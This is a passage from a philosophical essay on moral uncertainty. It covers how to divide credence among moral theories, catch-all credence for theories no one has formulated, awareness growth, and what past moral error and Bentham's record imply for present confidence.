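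Before she reads the paper, she can work out what to expect from this plan if T₁ is true. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the paper supports T₁, given that T₁ is true, is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6. The expected value of always choosing Up is therefore

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

and the expected value of always choosing Down is 4. The sums are the same if T₂ is true. She is following a plan that she knows to be worse, in expectation, on every theory she takes seriously. No one can object that this compares the units of different theories, because each sum assumes that one theory is true and uses only its values. The result holds whenever reading the paper shifts her credence by less than 1/4.

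The paper strangely determines which choice she faces, but Gustafsson reaches the same conclusion with a longer case that lacks this feature. She could avoid the problem by settling on Down in advance and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then be ignoring moral evidence, and that nothing makes the time when she formed the plan special. My Favourite Option fails in the same way, as do several rules that treat theories like voters. He concludes that the best policy may be to maximise expected moral value across theories, even though this requires exchange rates between them that look arbitrary.

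### Same verdicts, different theories

Gustafsson and Torpman's rule covers only the situations a person might actually face. A stricter rule would count two theories as one only if they gave the same verdicts in every possible case, including runaway trolleys and worlds with billions of extra people. Whether two theories count as one would then not depend on anyone's career plans, which affect the situations they might face. But the stricter rule would treat some theories as the same that most philosophers consider different.

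The best-known examples come from a project called consequentializing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, one starts with a nonconsequentialist theory and ranks outcomes so that the theory's verdicts follow from the rule that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. One such theory is that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any in which she doesn't. Lying is wrong on both theories, but on the original it is wrong because God wills that people not lie, and on the counterpart because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome.

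The method depends on counting the act itself, as well as what it causes, as part of the outcome. But counting broken promises as bad isn't enough. Most people think that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his and the others break theirs ranks higher for him, even if a bystander would rank it lower.

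The deontology in the running example can be treated the same way. Let D* be the theory that ranks every outcome in which the agent uses someone as a means below every outcome in which she doesn't. D* forbids the push in Footbridge, as D does, and agrees with D elsewhere too. (If every option involves using someone, both theories need a further rule, and D* can copy D's.) James Dreier holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that gives the same verdict on every act. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes this claim as the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. Douglas Portmore defended much the same claim in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007).

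If Dreier is right, and if theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, then every plausible theory is a form of consequentialism. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology would be wrong to list them as rivals, and her credence in consequentialism ought to be close to 1. But nobody should raise her credence that much because of a technique for rewriting theories. So either D and D* are different theories, or "consequentialism" in this sense is too broad for a credence in it to be informative.

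Philosophers disagree about which theories the technique works for. Paul Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that it fails even for Kant's ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Either the ranking leaves out features that matter to the verdicts, he says, or it includes them and the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Campbell Brown also thinks the technique has limits, for formal reasons. A case from Amartya Sen shows what can go wrong. A polite guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake on offer. He may take the medium piece if there is also a big and a small one, but if there are only the medium and the small, he must take the small one. A single ranking would have to put the small piece above the medium one to explain the second choice, but it would then forbid the medium piece in the first.

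If every option includes a description of the whole situation, no option ever appears twice, so some ranking will fit any set of verdicts. This is a problem for the reply that "the medium piece when it is the biggest" and "the medium piece when it isn't" are different options. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, regard such redescriptions as unilluminating and side with Brown.

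### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List describe a theory in two layers. The first is a function that assigns to each situation the set of permissible options. The second is an account of the reasons behind those verdicts, which specifies the properties of the options that matter in each situation and which combinations of properties outweigh others. In the cake case, one property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer, which depends on the other pieces on the plate. In Footbridge, the deontologist might say that two properties matter, how many people die and whether the bystander uses someone as a means, and that the second outweighs the first. The utilitarian would leave out the second.

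Two theories can agree about which acts are right but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of William Paley, the eighteenth-century theologian, who held that acts are right when they accord with God's will and that a perfectly good God wills everyone to maximise happiness. A secular utilitarian can agree with him about every act. Dietrich and List compare this to a problem in science, where rival theories can explain the same observations. Some philosophers of science think the choice between such theories matters little, and Dreier takes the same view of moral theories. Dietrich and List disagree, because moral theories are meant to explain why acts are right as well as identify which ones are.

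I think someone assigning credences has an even simpler reason to keep such theories apart, which is that evidence can bear on one and not the other. A good argument against the existence of God should lower her credence in Paley's view but may not affect her credence in secular utilitarianism. Her reactions to cases can't favour either theory, because the two agree on every case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she listed them as a single entry, she couldn't record the different effects of the argument about God.

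It is less clear that this separates D from D*. If both treat using someone as a means as the property that matters most, Dietrich and List's two layers may look the same for each. Someone who still sees two theories must think that they explain differently why that property matters, D by appeal to what people owe the man on the bridge and D* by appeal to a ranking of outcomes. An intuition about why the property matters might favour one of them, even though no intuition about the push could.

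Derek Parfit thought that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism (the view that right acts follow principles nobody could reasonably reject) agree about which acts are right. If he was right, someone torn between those three versions doesn't need to settle which is true before deciding how to act. She could count them as one theory when deciding what to do and as three when assessing arguments about them.

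### How fine the list has to be

Some uses of credences don't depend on how finely the theories are divided. The probability that an act is wrong is the sum of the credences in all the theories that forbid it, and splitting one of those theories into several versions doesn't change the sum. The same is true of expected value. In MacAskill's example, the option that all the prioritarians recommend has a 96% chance of being right whether they count as one theory or as 32. My Favourite Theory does depend on the division, because it selects the single theory with the highest credence. So does a rule that ignores every theory below 5%, which would discard all the prioritarians if they were counted as 32 theories.

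Even for the safe uses, a list is too coarse if it assigns one verdict to a family of theories whose members disagree. Suppose consequentialism has 60% and deontology 40%. Pushing the man in Footbridge would have a 60% chance of being right only if every version of consequentialism favored it, but a rights consequentialist who gives enough weight to the man's rights will forbid it. If the three versions have 20% each, the chance that pushing is right is only 40%. Each entry should be specific enough to have a definite verdict on the choice at hand. Sums of this kind don't require dividing it further, since that wouldn't change the total.

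The same holds for learning from evidence, with one extra trap. The probability of a piece of evidence on a family of theories is the average of its probabilities on the members, weighted by each member's share of the family's credence. Suppose that an intuition about someone's rights has a probability of 0.3 on total utilitarianism, 0.3 on average utilitarianism and 0.9 on rights consequentialism. With equal shares, its probability on consequentialism is 0.5, and updating the family as a block gives the right answer. But once she has had the intuition, rights consequentialism holds 60% of the family's credence, up from a third. If she then has an independent intuition of the same kind, with the same probabilities on each version, its probability on consequentialism is

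0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66

Someone who had kept only a single number for the family, and used 0.5 again, would now be too hard on consequentialism.

Gustafsson noticed another difficulty for expected value. Suppose all theories measure moral value on one universal scale. Then two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every possible choice and the reasons for it, while one assigns ten times as much value to everything. We can't tell them apart by their verdicts or explanations, but they contribute different amounts to a sum across theories. Suppose Harry has 6% credence that animals matter, and that eating meat would then be a wrong of size 20. The expected wrong is 1.2, which is more than the expected loss of enjoyment, 0.94, so he orders the vegetarian dish. If half of the 6% goes instead to a version of the same view that makes every value a tenth as large, the expected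 wrong falls to 0.66 and he orders the meat. Gustafsson sees no argument that could support one version of utilitarianism over the other, since the arguments for utilitarianism aren't about sizes on a universal scale. Any way of dividing credence between the versions is then arbitrary, which makes the resulting advice arbitrary too.

### Doing without complete theories

Many people who are unsure what to do have never had a complete theory in mind. In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Jennifer Carr proposes that they spread their credence over hypotheses that each assign values to their options. One of these hypotheses may match the values that the correct moral theory would assign. If the hypotheses share a unit, the agent can multiply each value by its credence and add the results as usual. Carr wants to avoid comparing the units of rival theories, but the proposal would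 also spare people from deciding whether two views count as one theory.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that leaving out the theories doesn't remove the problem with the units. He imagines Extani, who can't decide whether to eat fish because he can't decide between W. D. Ross, who believed in several independent moral duties, and the utilitarian Peter Singer. Extani then finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one function for such questions, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. He can now ignore the theories and divide his credence between the two functions. But he still has no reason to think that a unit of value means the same in both, so summing their values is no better justified than before.

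Inti's position is better. Her doubts about fish come from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her beside human concerns, but she suspects that this thought is prejudice. Assuming the thought is correct, she gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1, where 0 is morally neutral. Assuming it is mistaken, she gives eating the fish −6 and avoiding it still −1, because missing lunch is just as disappointing. She constructed both hypotheses herself with the same unit in mind. With credence 0.5 in each, eating has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she gives up the fish.

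Aboodi adds that Inti would be just as justified if she thought of her two hypotheses as moral theories. Her advantage is that she built both from her own intuitions. Someone who is unsure because experts disagree, or because a friend she respects has reached the opposite view, usually can't build hypotheses this way. That limits Carr's proposal a good deal, since other people's opinions are one of the more obvious sources of moral evidence.

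Inti also faces the problem of the list under this proposal. Aboodi requires that no two of her hypotheses have the same practical implications in every possible situation, which is again the test of whether theories give the same verdicts. Inti needs this requirement. Suppose she had three separate reasons for thinking animal suffering negligible, counted each as a hypothesis, and gave all four hypotheses equal credence. Eating would then have an expected value of (1 + 1 + 1 − 6)/4 = −0.75, which is higher than −1, so she would order the fish. Aboodi's requirement rules this out because the three hypotheses assign the same values, but it wouldn't if they assigned 1, 1.01 and 0.99.

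## Keeping some belief for theories no one has formulated

The true moral theory may not be among the ones a person knows, however carefully she divides them up. A philosopher who listed moral theories in 1750 couldn't have included Kant's, because Kant hadn't worked it out yet. Philosophers of science call theories that no one has thought of yet "unconceived alternatives."

If someone divides all her credence among the moral theories on her list, she gives a credence of 0 to the claim that they are all false. Bayes's theorem multiplies that 0 by other numbers, so it stays 0 and no evidence could persuade her that a theory was missing. Even if every theory on the list gave verdicts that seemed wrong in case after case, her credence would move to whichever did least badly.

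An entry that means "none of the above" avoids this. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, credits this "catch-all" to the philosopher of science Abner Shimony, who wrote about it in 1970. Suppose a woman gives 30% each to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and 10% to the catch-all. If she has left out a theory she already knows, such as the view that nothing is right or wrong, she should list it separately. She also doesn't need the catch-all for a new version of consequentialism, since the 30% for that family already covers it.

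### What the catch-all predicts

MacAskill and colleagues allow credences in partly specified theories, or even in single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. The catch-all is vaguer than either because it is defined only by the theories it excludes, so it is hard to say how probable any evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

Suppose the woman recoils from the push in Footbridge, and thinks this reaction had a probability of 0.8 on deontology, 0.6 on virtue ethics and 0.4 on consequentialism. Let q be its probability on the catch-all. Her new credence in deontology is

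0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × q) = 0.24 / (0.54 + 0.1q)

This is about 44% if q is 0 and 37.5% if q is 1. For a family of known theories, she could find q by averaging over the members, but she can't average over theories she can't describe. She can still compare the theories she knows, because the odds of deontology to consequentialism go from 1:1 to 2:1 whatever q is.

The gap widens as evidence accumulates. After five independent reactions with the same probabilities, her credence in the catch-all could be anywhere from 0 to about 45%. Neither extreme is realistic, since some unformulated theories would presumably forbid the push and others would require it. But she has no way to calculate where her credence should fall between them.

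A catch-all for "every other possibility" may not make sense to the person using it. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that to understand it, she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she knows. They accept vague possibilities. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. They therefore recommend a more modest "subjective catch-all", which covers only the possibilities that a person suspects she has left out.

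In ethics, a modest catch-all might cover only theories that philosophers could yet work out and that the person assigning degrees of belief would then take seriously. It is easier to guess what such theories would imply, because philosophers usually try to accommodate widely shared intuitions. But if nobody could ever formulate the true theory, the modest catch-all leaves it out.

### Acting on an unknown theory

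The catch-all also gives no verdicts. The simplest response is to ignore it and divide the other credences by 0.9, which gives each family a third. To see what this assumes, suppose that an act is better than the alternative by 1 on each of the three families, and that all the theories share a scale. If its average advantage on the catch-all is v, its expected advantage is 0.9 + 0.1v. She should therefore do it unless v is below −9, which would mean that its average disadvantage on the unformulated theories is more than nine times its advantage on the known ones.

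Sometimes people do have reason to expect unknown possibilities to favour one option. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She would go ahead under every contingency she can describe, but she decides against it because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have tended to be bad. They argue that she can still be maximising expected utility, because she gives the catch-all a probability and a utility, just as she does the contingencies she can describe.

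It is harder to find such a tendency in ethics. An unformulated theory might forbid the push in Footbridge or require it, and if we have no reason to expect one over the other, it is sensible to ignore the catch-all. But someone who delays an irreversible act can still do it later if a better theory supports it, so she has a reason to wait even without knowing what that theory will require. The strength of this reason depends on how much would be lost by waiting and how likely a better theory is to be formulated in time.

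Some writers doubt that anyone can put a value on possibilities she can't describe. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the philosopher Laurie Paul thinks a person can rely at most on the value of discovery itself. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) do assign a utility to consequences that are unimaginable and may not exist, but Steele and Stefánsson interpret this as measuring how much someone likes being surprised. That may be a fair way to evaluate a trip to an arts festival, but it wouldn't help with Footbridge, because whether someone enjoys moral surprises has no bearing on whether she may push a man off a bridge.

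### How large it should be

Nothing so far justifies 10% rather than 5% or 40%. Vallinder notes that people may well have to admit they haven't thought of everything, but it doesn't follow that they must put a precise probability on the possibility that they've missed something. Steele and Stefánsson suggest being more open to surprises in new or complex situations, and judging how open to be by how often similar situations have brought surprises before. For moral theories, the nearest equivalent of such a record is the history of moral error.

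In the example above, a catch-all with 5% would change the decision only if v were below −19, but one with 40% would change it if v were below −1.5. An act that the known theories favour only slightly might therefore be worth doing with a catch-all of 5% but not with one of 40%. A large catch-all also causes trouble for anyone who follows My Favourite Theory. With 40% in the catch-all and 20% in each family, their favourite would be the catch-all, which gives no advice.

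### When someone formulates a new theory

Suppose a philosopher publishes a theory that belongs to none of the three families. The woman can't use Bayes's theorem to decide what credence to give it, because the theorem revises existing credences and she had none in this theory. She has become aware of a new possibility, which decision theorists call awareness growth. This is different from learning which of the old possibilities is true.

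Vallinder thinks that in ethics people often have no credence in a claim because they have never considered it. His example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about someone who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use her kidneys for nine months. People who have never heard the story have no credence about whether she must stay connected. They haven't suspended judgment either, since that would require having considered the question.

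Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. One of their examples is Columbus, who could plan for losing ships, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he didn't know existed. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities and the credences in the rest grow in proportion. When awareness grows, Karni and Vierø have the old credences shrink in proportion to make room for the new possibility. If A and B are two old possibilities that can't both be true, P is the credence before and P⁺ the credence after, the rule is

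P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the woman had no catch-all and a third of her credence in each of the three families, giving the new theory 4% would reduce each family to 32%. With the catch-all, she can take the 4 points from its 10, leaving it at 6% and each family at 30%. Everything the catch-all originally covered still totals 10%, because the new theory was part of it.

Nothing in the rule justifies giving the new theory 4 points rather than 1 or 9. It is also unclear whether the catch-all should keep shrinking. If each new theory took 40% of what was left, the catch-all would fall below 1% after five theories, although a run of new theories seems more like a sign that others are still to come. She could restore the catch-all to 10% by reducing each family to about 28.7%, which would preserve the ratios among the families. But the new theory and the catch-all would then have 14% between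 them, up from 10%, and the rule doesn't allow their combined share to grow relative to the families.

### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson think the rule is sometimes wrong even about the ratios. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends. This seems reasonable, but it changes the ratio between two possibilities he had already considered.

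The same could happen with a moral theory. Suppose the woman gave deontology part of its 30% because she could think of no other good explanation for her recoil in Footbridge. The new theory explains it just as well, so she reduces deontology to 24%. She leaves the other two families at 30% each, since they never had this support, and gives the new theory 10% and the catch-all 6%. The odds of deontology to consequentialism fall from 1 : 1 to 4 : 5.

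A strict Bayesian could object that she must have made a mistake earlier. The recoil should have changed the odds between deontology and consequentialism only according to how probable it was under each theory, and a third theory doesn't affect those probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the man in their example may have had weaker evidence than he thought. But he discovered this by becoming aware of something new, and they see no reason for him to keep a ratio he now knows rested on a mistake.

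They also give a case from physics. Before Einstein, physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, but they hadn't thought of special relativity, under which it doesn't. Becoming aware of the theory and accepting it rightly changed their confidence in the two answers. Confidence in moral verdicts can change in the same way. Suppose deontology and virtue ethics forbid the push, consequentialism requires it, and the new theory forbids it too. Leaving the catch-all aside, the odds that pushing is wrong rise from 60 : 30 to 64 : 30, even though the three families stay at 30% each. The rule can therefore hold for the theories but fail for the verdicts, which she needs in order to decide.

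A weaker rule would preserve only her credences conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. Given that condition, pushing still has a two-thirds chance of being wrong. But Steele and Stefánsson reject this rule too, partly because of an example from Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think every such coin has a lion on the tails side, so your credence in seeing a lion is 0.5. Then you realise that some have Stonehenge there instead. Under the weaker rule, your credence in a lion stays at 0.5, given that the coin shows either heads or a lion. That conditional credence should be lower, since some tosses that land tails will show Stonehenge. A person who had assumed that all consequentialists favour pushing would be in the same position on first hearing of rights consequentialism.

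Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for revising credences when awareness grows. The ratio between the credences in two old possibilities should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison, but they admit that this is close to true by definition. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) worked on a more general version of the original rule, in which a discovery can also rule out old possibilities. This could matter in ethics if formulating a new theory exposed a contradiction in an old one.

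Many philosophers try to reach reflective equilibrium, in which their verdicts and principles fit together. Someone might judge that ordering steak was wrong and that saving a drowning child is obligatory, and only then think of a principle that explains both, such as maximising happiness. Because she hadn't considered the principle before, she had no credence in it to update. Vallinder concludes that if moral thinking often works like this, rationality constrains it less than Bayes's theorem suggests, and two reasonable people could respond differently to the same new theory. Philosophers still debate awareness growth, as in Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), but few have followed Vallinder in applying it to moral theories.

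### When every model may be wrong

The philosopher Luca Zanetti compares moral uncertainty with the uncertainty scientists face when they don't fully trust any of their models. A scientist may doubt the value of a number in an equation, or whether the equation includes all the relevant variables. Measuring the number more accurately won't resolve the second doubt.

Zanetti notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has increasingly expressed uncertainty as levels of confidence, from very low to very high, instead of precise probabilities. Its 2013 report also allowed for errors that its models might share. It called the range covering about 90% of the models' warming projections only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. This allowance works much like a catch-all, and scientists had to use their judgment to set its size.

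Zanetti worries about moral decisions that involve theories with low credence and very high stakes. In his example, someone has a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories on which option C is worth 100 and option A is worth nothing. She then learns of a third theory, on which A is worth 9,999, and gives it a credence of 0.01. The expected value of A is 99.99 and that of C is 99, so she should choose A even though she is 99% confident that it is worthless. Anyone who adds new theories to her list faces this problem, however little credence she gives them.

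Zanetti suggests that a person could be more cautious about her models than about ordinary risks. Such a person could compare the theories' values in several ways and choose an option that does well enough on most of them. She might then reject A, because its high value depends heavily on how she puts the theories on a common scale.

His proposal mainly concerns methods for comparing theories, and it offers less protection against a missing theory. An option can do well on every theory she knows and still be seriously wrong according to one she doesn't.

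## What past moral error says about present confidence

One way to judge how far to trust present moral views is to look at how often people in the past were sure of theirs and turned out to be mistaken. Many slave-owners and inquisitors seem to have sincerely believed that they were doing nothing wrong. Philosophers call an argument from such cases a pessimistic induction, and in ethics it goes like this:

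1. Most past societies were confident of moral views that people now think gravely wrong.
2. Present societies don't differ from past ones in any way that would make their confidence more reliable.
3. So some of the moral views that people are now confident of are probably gravely wrong too.

The argument comes from the philosophy of science. Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed successful theories that scientists later abandoned, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, argued that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that their successors came to accept. Laudan's argument is a reason to be less confident in the theories one is considering, and Stanford's is a reason to think that one has overlooked others.

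Both arguments need something like premise 2. Roush argues in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* that pessimists about science have to show that past scientists' unreliability is relevant to how reliable scientists are now, which is hard to do if scientists now use different methods. A pessimist about ethics likewise has to show that people today form their moral beliefs in much the same way as the Romans did.

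### Two arguments for an unknown catastrophe

Williams (2015) gives the fullest statement of the moral version in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of a society. He argues that present Western societies are probably committing one without knowing it.

In his inductive argument, Williams challenges the reader to name one other society that didn't oppress people for their race, sex or religion, exploit foreigners or approve of torture. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. If present values are correct, Williams's generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that. He expects that the first generation to get everything right will have had parents who got nearly everything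 right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. Williams says that he isn't a historian and that this is largely his own impression.

The disjunctive argument relies on the many ways a society could be wrong, rather than on history. A society could be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms people, how severely to punish, how much to give to the poor or what it owes future generations. On many of these questions it could go wrong in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year. If they don't, the country may be pressing about a million women a year to accept burdens they needn't bear. Pigs may matter too. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, killing 100 million pigs a year is as bad as killing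 a million people.

Suppose someone is 95% confident of each of 15 claims, such as that prisons or the treatment of the poor are not catastrophically wrong. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 15 are true is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so there is a 54% chance that at least one is false. Williams thinks this is conservative, because a full list would be longer and many of the possible errors exclude each other. If all 15 did, the chance of an error would be 15 × 5% = 75%. But errors can also come together. Someone who is wrong about how much she owes to strangers may be wrong about foreign aid, refugees and climate policy for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all 15 claims are true or false together, the chance of an error is only 5%.

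Since Williams can't say which practice is the catastrophe, he recommends general precautions, such as putting more resources into moral and scientific inquiry and keeping laws easy to change. In 1861 the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but the states didn't ratify it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

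### Judging the past by present standards

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that nobody can identify moral progress without moral standards. The same is true of moral error. Anyone who counts Roman slavery as a mistake relies on her present view that slavery is wrong. If the induction from past error then makes her doubt her present views in general, it also weakens her reason to accept its first premise, that past moral views were mistaken.

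This problem isn't fatal, because the conclusion is only that *some* present views are wrong. She can remain very sure about slavery and still suspect that at least one of her many other confident views is mistaken. Disagreement among past societies also supports part of premise 1 without relying on present standards. If half of them were certain that a practice was permissible and the other half were certain that it wasn't, then half were wrong, whichever view is correct. But where nearly all of them agreed, as they long did about slavery, only a later standard can show that they were mistaken.

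Williams's argument assumes that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what a society believes, and he writes for people who accept this. A relativist could reject the argument because she thinks a society can be wrong only by its own standards.

### Errors about facts and about who counts

Williams describes two people who called for killing Jews. One believed Jews deserved death for rejecting Jesus, and the other believed they belonged to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams treats these errors alike because they led to the same catastrophe. But they differ for someone assigning credences to moral theories, because convincing the second person that there was no conspiracy might have reversed his verdict without changing his moral theory.

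Errors about who counts are harder to classify. A Roman could have approved of slavery while holding that the right act produces the most well-being, if he left slaves out of the sum. He could also have approved of it while holding that one must never treat a person merely as a means, if he denied that slaves were persons in the relevant sense. Utilitarianism, as philosophers now define it, counts everyone equally, but the definition alone doesn't settle whether "everyone" includes fetuses or fish. The discovery that earlier people drew the boundary too narrowly therefore counts against narrow versions of every family of theories but does little to change the odds between the families.

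### Progress as a reason for confidence

The strongest case against premise 2 is that people have been getting better at ethics. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, points to a long shift in values and practices. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer argues that these changes are too widespread, and fit together too well, to be a coincidence, and that societies have become more liberal because liberal values are correct.

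He doesn't need to assume that anyone sees the whole truth. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, and they notice an error whose correction isn't too far from what everyone else believes. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so the society moves a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his argument, others could more easily see that atheists should be included.

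If this is right, people today are entitled to a degree of confidence in their moral views that the Romans weren't entitled to in theirs. Huemer compares people today to someone who accepts on expert authority that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Medieval people also trusted their experts, and they believed that an imbalance of four bodily fluids caused disease. Their mistake doesn't discredit the modern person's belief, because modern experts use a better method.

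Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, disputes Huemer's explanation and argues that the shift makes better sense if there are no moral truths independent of human minds. But even on Huemer's account, the process isn't finished. Locke was closer to the truth than most of his contemporaries and still wrong about atheists, so people living now should expect some of their own views to look as bad to their descendants. Moral progress is a good reason to think that present views contain fewer or smaller errors than past ones, but not that they contain none.

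It also does not favour any particular theory. Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He says that nearly all ethicists today, including most utilitarians and most Kantians, are liberals in this sense.

Someone who trusts the trend might try to anticipate it. If she expects people in a century to have discovered good reasons to give animals more weight, she should raise her credence in that view now, just as she would if she expected tomorrow's evidence to favour it. But her forecast may just be her present opinion attributed to future people.

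### Verdicts, theories and methods

The historical record mostly shows people's moral verdicts, through the laws and customs they were willing to act on. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* describes his argument that past errors about women, slaves and homosexual people were widespread, biased and correlated, even where people were very confident. Because the errors were correlated, agreement is weaker evidence that a view is right. For example, a million Romans who approved of slavery after similar upbringings did not reach that view independently.

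We have much less evidence of past error in moral theories than in particular moral verdicts. Few people in any society have held a moral theory in the philosopher's sense, and a philosopher's bad verdicts may not follow from his theory. Aristotle defended capturing slaves in war, but someone can accept that right acts are those a virtuous person would do and deny that a virtuous person would capture slaves. Kant wrote racist things, but he later changed his verdicts without giving up his basic theory, and condemned slavery and European colonialism in *Perpetual Peace* (1795).

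Some methods also have a bad record, especially trusting whatever one's own society finds obvious. If philosophers have chosen consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics because they fit the same intuitions, a fault in those intuitions weakens the support for all three. The odds between them might hardly change, but it would be more likely that nobody has listed the true theory.

### Credit for anticipating reform

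Some utilitarians think history favours their theory, because its early supporters defended reforms that most people now accept. The main example is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism. In 1789, he published an argument for laws against cruelty to animals, on the ground that the question is not whether they can reason or talk but "can they suffer?" (quoted in utilitarianism.net's *Jeremy Bentham*). Parliament passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822.

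Bentham's work on homosexuality was even further ahead of its time. In about 1785, when English courts could still sentence men to hang for sodomy, he wrote *Offences Against One's Self*, which was not published until 1978. He argued that sex between men caused the partners no pain, since both were willing, and gave nobody else anything to fear, since it involved only people who chose it. Their example could only lead others to do the same harmless thing. Voltaire had objected that the practice would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that if this justified burning such men alive, monks deserved to be roasted over a slow fire, because universal celibacy would end the species. He concluded that the principle of utility gave no ground for punishing sex between men, which England didn't decriminalise until 1967.

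The case is impressive because Bentham seems to have followed his theory against his own feelings. He calls sex between men an abomination and a perverted taste, though he was also anxious about expressing his views, so some of the disgust may have been for protection. Scientists often give a theory extra credit for predicting a result before anyone has observed it, because nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit. Bentham's principle deserves some credit of this kind. Kant, by contrast, condemned sex between men as a violation of one's duty to oneself.

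However, Bentham's verdict supports utilitarianism less than it seems to. Most deontologists today also think it wrong to punish consenting adults for having sex, so the verdict is about as likely on their theories as on utilitarianism, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Bentham's reaching it early adds little, because he would have drawn the same conclusion from the principle of utility even if the principle were false. The verdict favors utilitarianism only to the extent that deontologists had to adjust their theories to reach it, and a Kantian can reply that they merely corrected a bad inference of Kant's.

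Successes are also easy to pick in hindsight. UCL Press' *Bentham's Utilitarian Penal Code* describes Bentham's ideas from this period as a mixture: societies eventually adopted some, but have generally rejected or never tried others. He defended torture in some cases and thought that killing animals for food was acceptable. *Doubts about track record arguments for utilitarianism* adds his enthusiasm for the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance. It also notes that John Stuart Mill, who campaigned for women's suffrage, worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended "vigorous despotism" in the colonies. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and a utilitarian, wrote a book attacking Mill's views on liberty and women's rights. He is less famous than Mill, perhaps partly because Mill's views prevailed.

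People with quite different moral outlooks also anticipated reforms. In 1688, sixty years before Bentham was born, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, appealed to the golden rule in a protest against slavery. Massachusetts passed a law protecting animals in 1641, and in 1776 the clergyman Humphrey Primatt published a book on the sin of cruelty to animals. Mary Wollstonecraft defended the rights of women in 1792. Frances Power Cobbe, the subject of *Frances Power Cobbe and the Philosophy of Anti-Vivisection*, led the nineteenth-century British campaign against experiments on live animals. She was religious and rejected utilitarianism.

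These examples suggest that something other than moral theory may explain much of the pattern. As *Doubts about track record arguments for utilitarianism* notes, the leading early utilitarians were English, and English writers were already discussing animals and women's rights before Bentham. Bentham said he first became aware of the position of women when he was 11, well before he had a moral theory. The pattern could also be luck, since there are only a handful of famous utilitarians.

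A fairer test would count every reform that each theory's supporters proposed, including the failures, and compare their success rate with that of people from similar backgrounds who held other theories. Suppose later generations adopted 12 of the utilitarians' 20 proposals and 6 of the Kantians' 10. A list of successes would make the utilitarians look twice as good, although both groups had a success rate of 60%. Even with this test, a reform's success shows only that people came to accept it. Counting it in a theory's favour also requires judging that they were right to accept it.

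### How much to allow for error

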